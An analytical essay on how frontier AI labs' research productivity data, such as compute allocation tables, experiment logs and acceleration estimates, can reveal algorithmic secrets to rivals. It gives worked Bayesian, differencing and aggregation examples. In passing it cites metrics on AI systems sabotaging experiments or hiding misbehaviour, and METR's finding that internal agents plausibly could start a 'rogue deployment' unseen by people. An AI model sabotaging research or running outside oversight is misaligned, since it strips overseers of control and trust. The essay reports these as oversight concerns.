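# How AI Research Productivity Data Can Leak Algorithmic Secrets

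## Research productivity data and algorithmic secrets

Research productivity data are a company's internal records of how much research its staff and machines do, how fast they do it and how often it succeeds. The records cover experiments run, computing power used, hours worked by people and AI agents, and scores on standard tests over time. The companies at issue are frontier developers, the few firms that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three published some of these records in 2026.

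An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method, design choice or finding that lets a developer get a better model from the same computing power. Research at a frontier developer is largely a search for such secrets, so a detailed record of it reveals some of what the company tried, dropped and kept spending on. Outsiders mostly want this record because it is the most direct evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI development, but publishing it would also give it to the company's rivals.

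### What developers measure

OpenAI has published two large sets of figures. The first appeared in *Research acceleration* on September 6, 2026. The second, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), sorts the measurements into inputs (agent use, researchers' time), process (research activity, researchers' own views) and outputs (code, experiments, a benchmark index). Five kinds of figures matter most.

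Agent time is the simplest measure. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, writing and running code. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was still below the humans' total working time. For October, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) gives 5.7 agent-workdays a day per researcher, a slightly different denominator. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the August figure as more than three days of "research output" per human day. That is too generous, because the measure counts running time, and an agent that spends all night on a dead end adds as much to it as one that spends the night fixing the training code.

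OpenAI reported in its September text that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but it did not publish the number. The company added that its computing power had grown a good deal over the same period. More chips let people run more experiments whether or not agents help them.

Success rates by task length are closer to what outsiders want to know. In September OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had finished the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. It excluded uncertain outcomes and, in its trend chart, any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. According to The Rundown AI, the November report put success on two-to-four-hour tasks at 46% in October, up from 23% in March, and success on four-to-eight-hour tasks at 35%, up from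 13%. Researchers had also changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better delegation may explain part of the rise. Success also varies widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reported 79% success at checking training runs and 75% failure at complex coding for inference, the process of running finished models.

The spending figures also measure inference, the running of an already trained model. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day through coding agents, and the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. In October the median was $2,400, and Udinmwen put the heaviest users at up to $23,000. These figures use list prices for outside customers, so they track the volume of use, not what OpenAI pays to supply it. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*,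 Emberson fitted a trend to the researchers' usage. The two medians are consistent with the rate in the title, since they show a fourfold rise, or two doublings, in about two months.

Benchmark trends are the only kind of research productivity data that outsiders can compile themselves, because anyone with access to a released model can test it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models have gained 6 points a year.

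Developers hold much more detailed data than these. OpenAI's September post also broke down agents' output by research phase, from deciding what to work on to communicating results, and charted how computing power shifted between model classes after a security incident.

### Why outsiders ask for the records

AI models now write code and run experiments that go into the next models. If the next models do that work better, they could speed up the development of their successors. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) explain that dangerous capabilities could then arrive before the defences against them, and governments could have even less time to respond than they have now. They add that this acceleration might not happen. Computing power could run short, or a step that only people can do, such as choosing the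 research direction, could limit the pace however much of the other work AI takes over.

Public benchmarks cannot show how much of a gain in model performance came from AI. METR (2026), an evaluator (an outside organisation that examines developers' models or internal data), pointed out in July that benchmark trends lag because a gain is visible only once a finished model has it. To work out AI's share of the gain, an analyst must also estimate how much human researchers and extra computing power contributed, and the companies hold those numbers internally.

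Developers' own safety policies give outsiders another reason to ask for productivity data. Anthropic's policy, as Chan and colleagues describe it, sets a threshold at AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement is a model as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Outsiders need some of a company's records to tell whether it has crossed such a threshold.

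Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and rate the sensitivity of each. They also name four that governments could collect through confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide aggregates.

| Metric proposed by Chan and colleagues | Sensitivity | Candidate for confidential reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI performance on AI research tasks | Low | |
| 2. The same, against humans and human–AI teams | Low to moderate | |
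| 3. Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage | Low to moderate | |
| 4. Misalignment evaluations | Low to moderate | |
| 5. Compute efficiency improvements | Low to moderate | |
| 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | Low | |
| 7. AI use in high-stakes decisions | High | Yes |
| 8. Researchers' time allocation | Low to moderate | |
| 9. Defects in AI-generated research output | Moderate to high | |
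| 10. Incidents of AI subverting research | Moderate to high | Yes |
| 11. Researcher headcount and performance | Moderate to high | |
| 12. Distribution of computing power | High | Yes |
| 13. Computing's share of research spending | Moderate | Yes |
| 14. Lists of what AI may do without approval | Moderate to high | |

The confidential list includes computing's share of spending, which is rated "Moderate", but omits headcount, which has a higher rating, partly because outsiders can already estimate headcount from sites such as LinkedIn. The ratings also combine concerns about embarrassment and security with concerns about helping competitors, so a number that a company calls sensitive does not necessarily reveal an algorithmic secret. A count of incidents in which AI systems sabotaged experiments or hid misbehaviour would embarrass a company and might expose weak points in its security,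 but a rival would learn little from it about how to train a model. The distribution of computing power, by contrast, reveals a developer's resources relative to its competitors and how productive its research is. Chan and colleagues note that many developers stopped disclosing the computing power behind their main training runs in 2024.

Metric 5 measures how much less computing power a developer needs this year than last to reach the same score, which is close to a measure of the combined value of its algorithmic secrets. Chan and colleagues still rate its sensitivity low to moderate, and expect that leading companies might publish it to attract customers and staff. That seems right, because a single total gives the size of the gain but not its source. Headcount is rated more sensitive partly because the performance data that go with it can include a team's stated objectives, which can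 reveal research strategy.

### What counts as an algorithmic secret

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) defines "insights" as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve the efficiency, performance or deployability of AI systems. An algorithmic secret is an insight of this kind that its developer has not published. Some insights concern training, such as the architecture of the model or a way of cleaning data at scale. Some apply after the main training run, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers. Others make a finished model cheaper to run or improve its output.

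Algorithmic secrets differ from model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run that model the same day, while a thief who copies an algorithmic secret can use it in every model trained afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of RLHF. An adversary who had learned of it before its inventors published would have gained no model, but could have made each later model much more useful. Weights can also stay on a few guarded servers, whereas secrets are scattered across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them.

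The RAND definition excludes raw training data but includes new methods of choosing or cleaning data. Source code overlaps with algorithmic secrets, because someone who steals a training system's code also gets the methods written into it. But a secret can leak without any code. A complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines, while a useful trick for adjusting a model may take only a few sentences to describe.

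The definition also excludes computing power, so a table of how many chips each team has is not an algorithmic secret, though it may still point to one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list observability among the properties that decide how hard an insight is to protect. They note that outsiders can partly infer some architectures from published benchmark results or from a model's speed, while a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace in the finished product. A leaked or published research record might be the only outside sign that such a trick exists.

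Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That is a gain of 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8 times a year, which they round to threefold. At that rate, a developer that kept two years of improvements (three halvings) secret would need an eighth of the computing power of a rival still using the old methods. Real leads are less complete, because rivals make their own discoveries and researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs.

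The eight-month figure is historical, and its data stop before the first reasoning models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still apply the threefold annual rate to the present. Combined with training runs whose computing power grows about fivefold a year, it would multiply effective computing power about fifteen times annually. That estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024. The index cannot replace the older estimate because it combines the effects of better methods and bigger training runs, but it suggests that the pace before 2024 is a doubtful guide to the pace after. The gain from a method also depends on scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a small training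 run and 26 times as efficient in one thirty times larger.

### Who reads the data

The data have four possible audiences: the public, evaluators, governments and competitors.

Published data on research productivity lets the public check what others claim about AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with influential forecasts. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave a task length for AI, at an 80% success rate, that was 33 times what OpenAI measured on its own researchers' work and 41 times what Google measured. Publishing such data can therefore weaken a prediction of runaway progress as easily as support one.

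An evaluator can see material that the public cannot, under an agreement that limits what it may disclose. It can also check the metrics, which matters because developers would collect most of them themselves. Chan and colleagues worry that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. METR did this kind of work at Anthropic in autumn 2026, but The Rundown AI noted that the company redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative.

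Governments can compel disclosure, and the EU's AI Act already requires some reporting of training compute. Confidential reporting of the kind Chan and colleagues propose would let officials compare companies without publishing any one company's figures. OpenAI has gone further in principle, writing in September that the law should require developers to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. It also said it would balance its own openness against protecting proprietary information, but did not say how it would weigh the two.

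When a developer publishes research productivity data, its competitors can see it too, usually on the same day. The risk is narrower when the developer shares the data only with evaluators or governments, but it can still reach competitors through a breach, a careless report, or an employee who later joins a rival.

Competitors are also the best equipped to use this data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a stolen insight is worth little to someone without the computing power, data and engineers to use it, and the same is presumably true of a hint. A journalist who learns that one line of work at OpenAI tripled its experiments in a quarter can report it, but a rival frontier developer can compare the number with its own failed attempts and has the chips to try again.

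## How productivity records reveal a research programme

Productivity data leaks information to the extent that it changes what a rival believes. A rival already has opinions about which methods work, how much they cost to develop and what its competitors are betting on, and even a long published record leaks nothing if it leaves those opinions unchanged. A single number can leak a great deal if it leads the rival to devote a month of its computing capacity to a method it had dismissed, even if the number doesn't describe the method.

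Lists of confidential items miss some of what productivity records reveal. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) list confidential items for outside evaluations of AI models, including architecture, training details, datasets and the procedures a model uses to produce its answers. But they also point out that some harmless-looking items matter because of what an outsider can infer from them. A developer may hide the probabilities its model gives to each possible next word, since researchers can use them to work out details of the architecture. Even a precise version label could reveal something. Research productivity data mostly leak secrets in the same way, through what outsiders can infer from the log of experiments, the division of computing power and the record of which ideas survived.

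### The experiment log

OpenAI describes much of AI research as an effort to get an improvement into one of its core models. Researchers design the change, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and merge successful ideas into a core training run. An experiment log records an idea's progress through these steps. In a hypothetical log for one research direction, a line of work made of many related experiments, the developer has removed the method's name and all the results.

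| Week | Number of runs | Chips per run | Chips in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 16 | 768 |
| 2 | 48 | 16 | 768 |
| 4 | 6 | 256 | 1,536 |
| 6 | 2 | 4,096 | 8,192 |

An experienced researcher could guess most of what happened from the log. Ninety-six small runs of equal size look like a sweep, in which a team tries one idea under many settings. The six larger runs probably used the best settings from the sweep. In week 6 the team used more than twice as many chips as in the other three weeks combined, and managers seldom approve such an increase for an idea that failed at the previous size. So the log suggests that the method worked, at least on 256 chips. A log that stopped after week 2 would suggest that the idea had failed.

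The sizes are also informative because some methods show gains only at scale, as the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM illustrates. A rival that had tried the same idea on 16 chips and dropped it after seeing no gain would learn from the log that it may have stopped too early.

A rival can also learn from the order of experiments. If a new research direction starts the week after two big runs, it probably builds on them. If three directions stop in the same week and a fourth doubles in size, the fourth has probably produced better results than the others.

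Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation as the main defence for algorithmic secrets, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it. A productivity database works against this defence because it gathers into one place what a company might otherwise spread across a dozen teams. Whoever obtains it sees more of the programme than most employees do.

Publishing only counts is much safer. OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter hit a record in August, but a rival cannot tell from this which experiments they ran. The company also charted daily posts in an internal channel where researchers ask for technical help. The fall in posts supports its claim that agents now do much of the troubleshooting, and a competitor could probably make little use of the chart.

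### Computing power over time

Computing power is scarce at every frontier developer, so giving one team more usually means giving another less. How a company divides its computing power therefore shows which projects its managers believe in, and those managers have seen the results. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper on how governments might oversee AI through its chips, warns that some of the details regulators want are so confidential that only a select group of employees can see them.

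Suppose a developer publishes a quarterly table showing the share of its research computing power that goes to each direction. A rival recognises one label as a particular training method, whose share has risen from 2% to 15%. Before seeing the table, the rival gave the method a 10% chance of working. From its own experience, it roughly estimates that such a rise happens for 60% of methods that work and 5% of those that don't, because companies sometimes back a method that never pays off.

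Out of 1,000 methods like this one, 100 would work and 900 would fail. Of the 100 that work, 60 would get the big rise in computing power. Of the 900 that fail, 45 would get it too. The rival is looking at one of those 105 cases, and in 60 of them the method works:

60 / (60 + 45) = 57%

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. In odds form, it multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the evidence appears when the hypothesis is true as when it is false. Here the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 60/5 = 12, so the new odds are 12 to 9.

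A 57% belief that a method works can change what a rival does. If a proper test takes one unit of computing power, a 10% chance of success justifies the test only when success is worth more than ten units. At 57%, the test is justified when success is worth more than about 1.75 units. Many methods that a sensible research manager would skip at 10% look worth testing at 57%.

A flat line in the table also leaks information. Of the 1,000 methods, 895 show no rise, and only 40 of those work, so a flat line lowers the rival's belief that a method works from 10% to about 4.5%. That is a small change for one method, but a rival that sees thirty flat lines learns of thirty methods it probably need not try.

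The calculation works only if a line in the record corresponds to a method. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three public measures and includes a snapshot from inside the company, so at least one frontier developer thinks some version of this record is safe to publish. A split between research and serving customers, for example, would show a rival the company's priorities without revealing any technique, but the risk grows as the categories get narrower.

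### Outcomes and dead ends

The most revealing record is a list of outcomes. Suppose a quarterly table lists twelve candidate changes to a model, of which four went into the main training run and eight did not. A developer puts a change into its main run only after testing it, because a mistake at that stage can waste months. A rival who sees the table can therefore tell, with almost no inference, which changes the developer tested and approved.

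The eight failures are also useful to a rival. Suppose the rival has ten ideas for solving a problem and knows that exactly one will work, but has no reason to favour any of them. Testing them one at a time, it will need 5.5 tests on average to find the right one. If a competitor's records rule out six of the ten, the average falls to 2.5. The records cut the search by more than half without identifying the idea that works.

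The search is often the expensive part. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported $5.6 million in computing costs for its V3 model's final training run. DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one component to see what it contributes. Analysts have put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. That total covers much more than failed experiments, so the two figures don't give the cost of those experiments, but they do show that the final run accounted for little of the spending.

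Lawyers call this kind of information negative know-how, or a negative trade secret. In *Transforming the Pile of Junk*, Ferzacca (2020) writes that companies can protect the abandoned research and failed experiments behind every successful technology as trade secrets, and regrets that this keeps the material from engineers who could use it. As in the example of the ten ideas, anyone who starts out knowing the dead ends can avoid spending time and money on them (Giri, Pastor and Freed, 2023, *Trade Secret Valuation in IP Disputes*).

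*Severed Knowledge* (Jones Day, 2025) describes a 2002 Connecticut case, *Avery Dennison Corp. v. Finkle*, in which the court barred a former employee of a maker of writing implements from joining a competitor, partly because of what the employee knew about concept testing, "including 'dead ends'". Such orders are rare. Pritt, a lawyer who has written on the question in California, thinks it is unclear whether negative know-how can be a trade secret there at all, given the state's strong policies in favour of job mobility and open competition. *Protecting “What Not to Do” as a Negative Trade Secret* says California generally does protect it, but that courts struggle to separate it from an employee's general skill and experience. California law matters most here because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco.

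Trade secret law protects only information that is kept secret, so a company cannot use it against a rival that draws its own conclusions from a table the company published.

Records of abandoned methods are less reliable evidence than records of successful ones, though. If a model improves after a change goes into its main training run, the method has worked at least once. A team may drop a method because the idea is bad, but also because its code had a bug, it tested at too small a scale or it ran out of time. A rival that rules out the methods a competitor dropped may therefore rule out one that would have worked.

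### Differencing OpenAI's figures

A developer can try to limit what its productivity records reveal by publishing changes without levels. For example, it might say that one team's computing power fell by half without saying how much the team had. But readers can sometimes combine several published figures to work out one that the publisher left out, which is called differencing. OpenAI's post of September 6, 2026 provides a small real example.

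On August 7 OpenAI put extra security restrictions on Astra, its newest class of models, after preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. The post describes the effect on reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. In the following week:

- computing power for Astra-class models fell 59.2%;
- computing power for other model classes rose 17.2%;
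- the rise offset about 85% of the Astra-class fall.

None of these figures gives Astra's share of the total, but together they fix it. Call that share *a*, measured just before the new restrictions, so that the other classes had 1 − *a*. The Astra-class fall was 0.592*a* and the rise elsewhere was 0.172(1 − *a*). The third statement links them:

0.172(1 − *a*) = 0.85 × 0.592*a*

Solving this gives *a* ≈ 0.255, so Astra-class work had been about 25% of the analysed total. Afterwards it kept 40.8% of its former computing power, or 10.4% of the old total. The total also shrank by about 2%, so the new share was about 11%.

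The result barely depends on the rounding in "about 85%". If the true figure was anywhere between 80% and 90%, the starting share was between 24% and 27%. Even without the 85%, a reader could have come close. OpenAI also wrote that the total was "largely unchanged", and treating it as exactly unchanged gives a starting share of 22.5%.

OpenAI has probably lost nothing by this. A footnote to the accompanying chart mentions "Astra compute shown here", which suggests that the chart plots Astra-class work separately. If so, a reader could estimate the split by eye, and the algebra only makes that estimate more precise. The 25% also covers only the RL workloads that OpenAI analysed, during a period when earlier restrictions were already in force, so Astra's share in an ordinary week could be much higher.

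The same arithmetic would matter more if the two groups were training methods instead of model classes. Someone drafting a post like this one could check each of its three sentences for secrets and find none, because the information comes out only when the sentences are combined. Rules for publishing totals exist largely to catch such combinations.

### Linkage with public clues

Rivals can also match a record with information from other sources about the same people, models or events. This is called linkage, and it can identify a line that the developer left anonymous.

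Suppose a company labels its research directions with letters, and Direction F triples its computing power in March. According to their online profiles, several specialists in one training technique joined the company in February. Their last paper at their old employer was on that technique, and they haven't published since. A rival now has a good guess at what Direction F is. If it also thinks that a hiring burst like this is three times as common for methods that work as for methods that fail, it can multiply the ratio of 12 from the earlier calculation by 3 to get 36. The odds that the method works then rise from 1:9 to 36:9, or 80%. That is too high if the two clues have a common cause, which they may well have, since a manager who backs a method will usually give it both people and chips.

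Silence can also be a clue, because competitors may reasonably suspect that a subject has become important when a company stops publishing on it. Bucknall and colleagues contrast OpenAI's GPT-3 paper with its later GPT-4 report, which gave no architectural details, citing the competitive landscape.

Outsiders can also infer a research programme from finished models. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. On this account, 18 months of gains came entirely from post-training, the work done on a model after its initial training on text, and in particular from scaling up RL. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reaches a compatible view from estimates of computing power, arguing that post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or too much of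 the computing power needed for experiments. Outsiders had therefore worked out the broad shape of OpenAI's programme without an internal compute table, though they would have learned it sooner and with less doubt from such a table.

OpenAI's September post included a chart of the median researcher's daily spending on agents, which stayed at roughly $150 to $165 from June into July, then climbed to about $600 by late August. The day the post appeared, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, wrote that his best guess was that employees gained access in late July to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the chart revealed roughly when an internal release took place and gave a hint of how long OpenAI uses a model before selling it.

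The guess may be wrong. On July 20 OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, restored it under heavy restrictions and paused RL on its latest models for two weeks. Researchers may have given more work to agents because they had to rebuild their workflows or couldn't run their usual experiments. A rival couldn't tell from the chart alone which explanation is right, but perhaps could with one more fact, such as a remark by a former employee.

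Repeated releases can also reveal more than a single one. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, a 2026 study of companies that disguise their numbers before sending them to a language model, tested how much an attacker could recover from a series of linked queries. One disguise replaced each number with another but preserved their order, using a new secret key every time. The attacker's recovery of the hidden profit margins rose from 25.0% to 59.4% after 16 queries. The experiment used artificial business data, so the percentages do not carry over to research records. But quarterly productivity reports are also linked releases about the same programme, so a figure that is harmless in the first report may reveal more when combined with later ones.

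### One acceleration factor, or one for each stage

The acceleration factor is the current rate of model improvement divided by the rate in an earlier reference period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates Anthropic's at roughly two. That number is very useful to a government worried about runaway progress but nearly useless to a rival choosing between methods.

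A rival that learns Anthropic's pace doubled learns little about whether a particular method works. Almost any mixture of methods could have produced the doubling, so it is about as likely if the method works as if it fails. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so by Bayes' rule the rival's odds barely change. The rival does learn that Anthropic is moving fast, which might lead it to spend more in general, but it could have inferred much of that from Anthropic's released models.

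Even the broad causes of the acceleration are uncertain. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates less than 50%, reasoning that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips to run their ideas on. The calculation uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, with AI's work counted as labour. Under that formula, progress doubles if labour rises 3.5-fold with compute fixed, if compute rises 4.7-fold with labour fixed, or if both double. An outsider who knows only that progress doubled can't tell which of these happened. The factor of two is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks,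 and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

A breakdown by training stage reveals much more than an overall figure. Suppose a developer's models used to gain ten points a year on some index, five from pre-training (the initial training on text) and five from post-training. They now gain 20, five from pre-training and 15 from post-training. The overall figure shows only that annual gains doubled, while the breakdown shows that the gains from post-training tripled and those from pre-training stayed the same. A competitor that divides its research evenly between the stages would learn that it should probably reconsider. Breaking down the 15 points by method would also show competitors which methods to copy.

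How much a stage breakdown leaks also depends on when it is published. OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, included a chart in which scores rose with the amount of RL, so its rivals knew early on that the RL stage mattered. A breakdown published afterwards would have revealed how much it mattered and that pre-training had stalled.

This pattern fits what happened at Anthropic. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and Anthropic said its redactions were aimed at information that could accelerate other developers. METR says some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic asked it to withhold. That would make sense if just naming a category of information gave a clue to its contents.

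### What a rival still cannot tell

Computing power can rise for many reasons. OpenAI says that most Astra-class RL runs between July 20 and August 6, measured by chips, were tests of new safety and security measures. A competitor that saw only the quantity of Astra computing power might have taken those runs for work on a better model. The 17.2% rise in the other classes a few weeks later is even easier to misread. It happened because OpenAI had restricted Astra and researchers found other uses for the chips, but without that explanation it looks like a sign of confidence in the older models.

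Such cases weaken the evidence by raising the share of failures that also see a rise. If rises follow 20% of failures instead of 5%, the likelihood ratio drops from 12 to 3. The effect on the rival depends on what it believed to begin with:

| Belief before seeing the rise | Belief after, if 5% of failures see a rise | Belief after, if 20% of failures see a rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 3% |
| 10% | 57% | 25% |
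| 50% | 92% | 75% |

A rival that thought the method hopeless still thinks so in the last column of the table. A rival that had already adopted the method would gain almost nothing from the records, even if they revealed its competitor's plans. Undecided companies learn the most, and a developer usually doesn't know which of its competitors are undecided.

Missing context also makes productivity records hard to interpret. METR spent 11 weeks on its assessment, saw internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, yet found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. METR's question was harder than a competitor's would be, because it is more difficult to find out how much AI speeds up research than which method a company favours. But a competitor would have the numbers without the interviews.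 Even if it guessed a method correctly, it would still have to make the method work, which can fail for reasons that productivity records don't contain.

A rival can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of an idea it already has, but a productivity table can also give it new ideas. If a line in the table is called "training on X" and the rival had never thought of training on X, it gets the idea from the label alone.

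## Aggregated figures and delayed release

Aggregation means publishing totals or averages over many items instead of the items themselves. Statistical agencies have used it for decades to describe an industry without exposing any one firm. They test each total before release because a total can reveal one of the figures in it. The same tests work for research productivity data. The items may be companies, when a government adds up figures from the industry, or research directions, when one developer adds up its own figures.

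### Tests for a safe total

The simplest test is a minimum cell size. A cell is one figure in a published table, and the agency releases it only if enough contributors supplied data for it, commonly at least three. Two are never enough, because each can subtract its own figure from the total and get the other's exactly.

A head count doesn't show how unequal the contributions are, so agencies also use a dominance rule. They withhold a cell when its *n* largest contributors account for more than *k* per cent of the total, where the agency chooses *n* and *k*. With *n* = 2 and *k* = 85, an agency withholds any total in which two firms account for more than 85 per cent.

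Under the p-percent rule, the agency works out how closely one contributor could estimate another's figure. The best-placed reader is the second-largest contributor, because it can subtract more than anyone else except the largest itself. What remains is the largest contributor's figure plus everything from the smaller ones. If the smaller ones add up to very little, the remainder is a good estimate of the largest. Write *T* for the total and *x*₁ and *x*₂ for the two largest contributions. The agency blocks the total when

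*T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁

### Four companies and one total

Chan and colleagues suggested that governments might collect some sensitive metrics as industry-wide aggregates. Suppose four companies report 600, 300, 60 and 40 units of computing power, and the government publishes only the total of 1,000.

The second company subtracts its own 300 and learns that the other three have 700 between them, so the largest has at most 700. The true figure is 600, so the estimate is only 17% too high. The total fails a 20% rule because the two small companies have 100 units between them and would need at least 120 to hide the largest. It also fails the dominance rule above, since the top two hold 90%. It would pass a minimum cell size of three.

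Adding contributors hides the largest company's figure only if the new ones are big enough. If ten start-ups reporting one unit each joined, the total would cover 14 companies, but the second company could still estimate the largest company's figure to within 18%. Adding a single company with 200 units instead would raise the error to 50%. Contributors can also share their figures with each other. If the second and third companies did so, they could work out that the largest reported no more than 640 units, which is within 7% of the true figure.

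The p-percent rule assumes that the second company knows nothing about the small ones, but at the AI frontier it would know a good deal. Epoch AI publishes estimates of computing capacity for five developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), these estimates cover the chips each developer uses, including those it rents. If estimates like these put the two small companies in the example at a combined 80 to 120 units, the second company can work out that the largest has between 580 and 620, which is accurate to within about 3%.

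Individual figures would be much harder to work out from a total for five developers of similar size. If they reported 300, 250, 200, 150 and 100 units, the second-largest company could subtract its own figure from the total, but its estimate of the largest company's figure would be 150% too high, and the total would easily pass a 20% rule. If outside estimates of the three smaller companies, which have 450 units together, were accurate to within 10%, the second company's error would shrink to at most 45 units, or 15% of the largest company's figure, and the total would fail the rule. The five leading developers are probably less equal in size than in this example. Epoch AI put OpenAI at roughly 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the five together at probably under half. OpenAI would then make up at least 20–30% of a five-company total.

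Repeated totals are worse because contributors also learn about changes. Suppose the four-company total rises from 1,000 to 1,250 in the next quarter while the second company grows from 300 to 320. The second company can then work out that the other three gained 230 units. If the two small companies started with 120 units between them and at most doubled, the largest added at least 110. A rival would care more about that increase than about the largest company's level.

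A government could publish a range instead, say 750 to 1,250. The second company could conclude only that the largest has at most 950, which is 58% above the true figure. But the public would miss a 20% rise in the industry's computing power unless it moved the total outside the range. Adding random noise, the method behind differential privacy, obscures a total in a more controlled way.

Narrow categories make the problem worse. A total for all computing power might have five real contributors, but a total for one new kind of training might have only two, in which case each can subtract its own figure to get the other's exactly. The categories that overseers care about most, such as computing power that AI agents use to run their own experiments, may have the fewest contributors.

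Pooling works better for judgements than for quantities. METR pooled its findings across companies for its first Frontier Risk Report, as its *Progress Report* (2026) explains. It saw non-public information at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Because this conclusion contains no figures, a competitor can't subtract its own numbers to work out another company's. But the public also can't tell whether one of the four companies worried METR more than the others.

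### Hiding cells in a table

Published tables usually include row and column totals, which can reveal the value of a single hidden cell. Suppose a developer wants to publish how much computing power it gave to three kinds of work in each of two quarters, but hide the second-quarter figure for reinforcement learning (RL).

| | Q1 | Q2 | Both quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 40 | 35 | 75 |
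| RL | 30 | 55 | 85 |
| Data work | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Total | 90 | 115 | 205 |

If the developer blanks only the 55, a reader can calculate it from the RL row (85 − 30) or the Q2 column (115 − 35 − 25). Blanking the 30 as well prevents the row calculation but not the column one. To prevent both, the developer also has to blank two cells in another row, such as both figures for data work. Statisticians call these extra blanks secondary suppression.

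With those four cells removed, a reader can still work out a range for RL's second-quarter figure. RL and data work together had 50 units in Q1 and 80 in Q2, and RL had 85 over the two quarters, so RL's Q2 figure must be between 35 and 80. The reader can no longer tell whether RL grew or shrank, since it could have gone from 50 to 35 or from 5 to 80. Protecting the one secret figure this way removes four of the six detailed figures, including three that weren't secret.

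Whether blanking a figure in a table protects it also depends on what the developer has already published. If last quarter's report gave the figure, blanking it now does not keep it secret. Whoever prepares the table has to check it against every earlier release, including blog posts and interviews.

### Totals inside one company

OpenAI's own figures mostly cover its whole research organisation. In its September post, OpenAI counted everyone in that organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An average over such a large and mixed group is hard to trace back to one line of work.

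OpenAI's chart of agents' success rates uses a cut-off of 50 sessions and 50 users, which works as a minimum cell size. OpenAI does not explain the rule alongside the chart, and it may have wanted accuracy as much as confidentiality. A success rate of 50% measured on 50 sessions has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so smaller samples would mostly show noise.

The rule hides individual people well, but it protects research directions less, because 50 researchers may all be working on the same one. It also doesn't limit how much of a figure can come from one person, so a data point would pass if 49 people ran one session each and a fiftieth ran 400. To protect algorithmic secrets, a developer would have to count the research directions behind each figure and check that none of them accounts for most of it.

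Counting contributors is least useful for protecting the biggest projects. If a developer does only one main pre-training run in a quarter, its pre-training total for that quarter will be close to the size of that run, even if hundreds of people worked on it.

A median is safer to publish than a total because it barely moves when one small team triples its use. It also doesn't show how much the heaviest users spend, and their work might be the best sign of where research is heading. A total can depend mostly on a few people. In an organisation of 100 people where 90 spent OpenAI's August median of $600 a day and ten spent its 90th-percentile figure of $7,000, those ten would account for 56% of all spending. A jump in the total could then come from a single team, and a rival who knew which team was busy could guess what it was doing.

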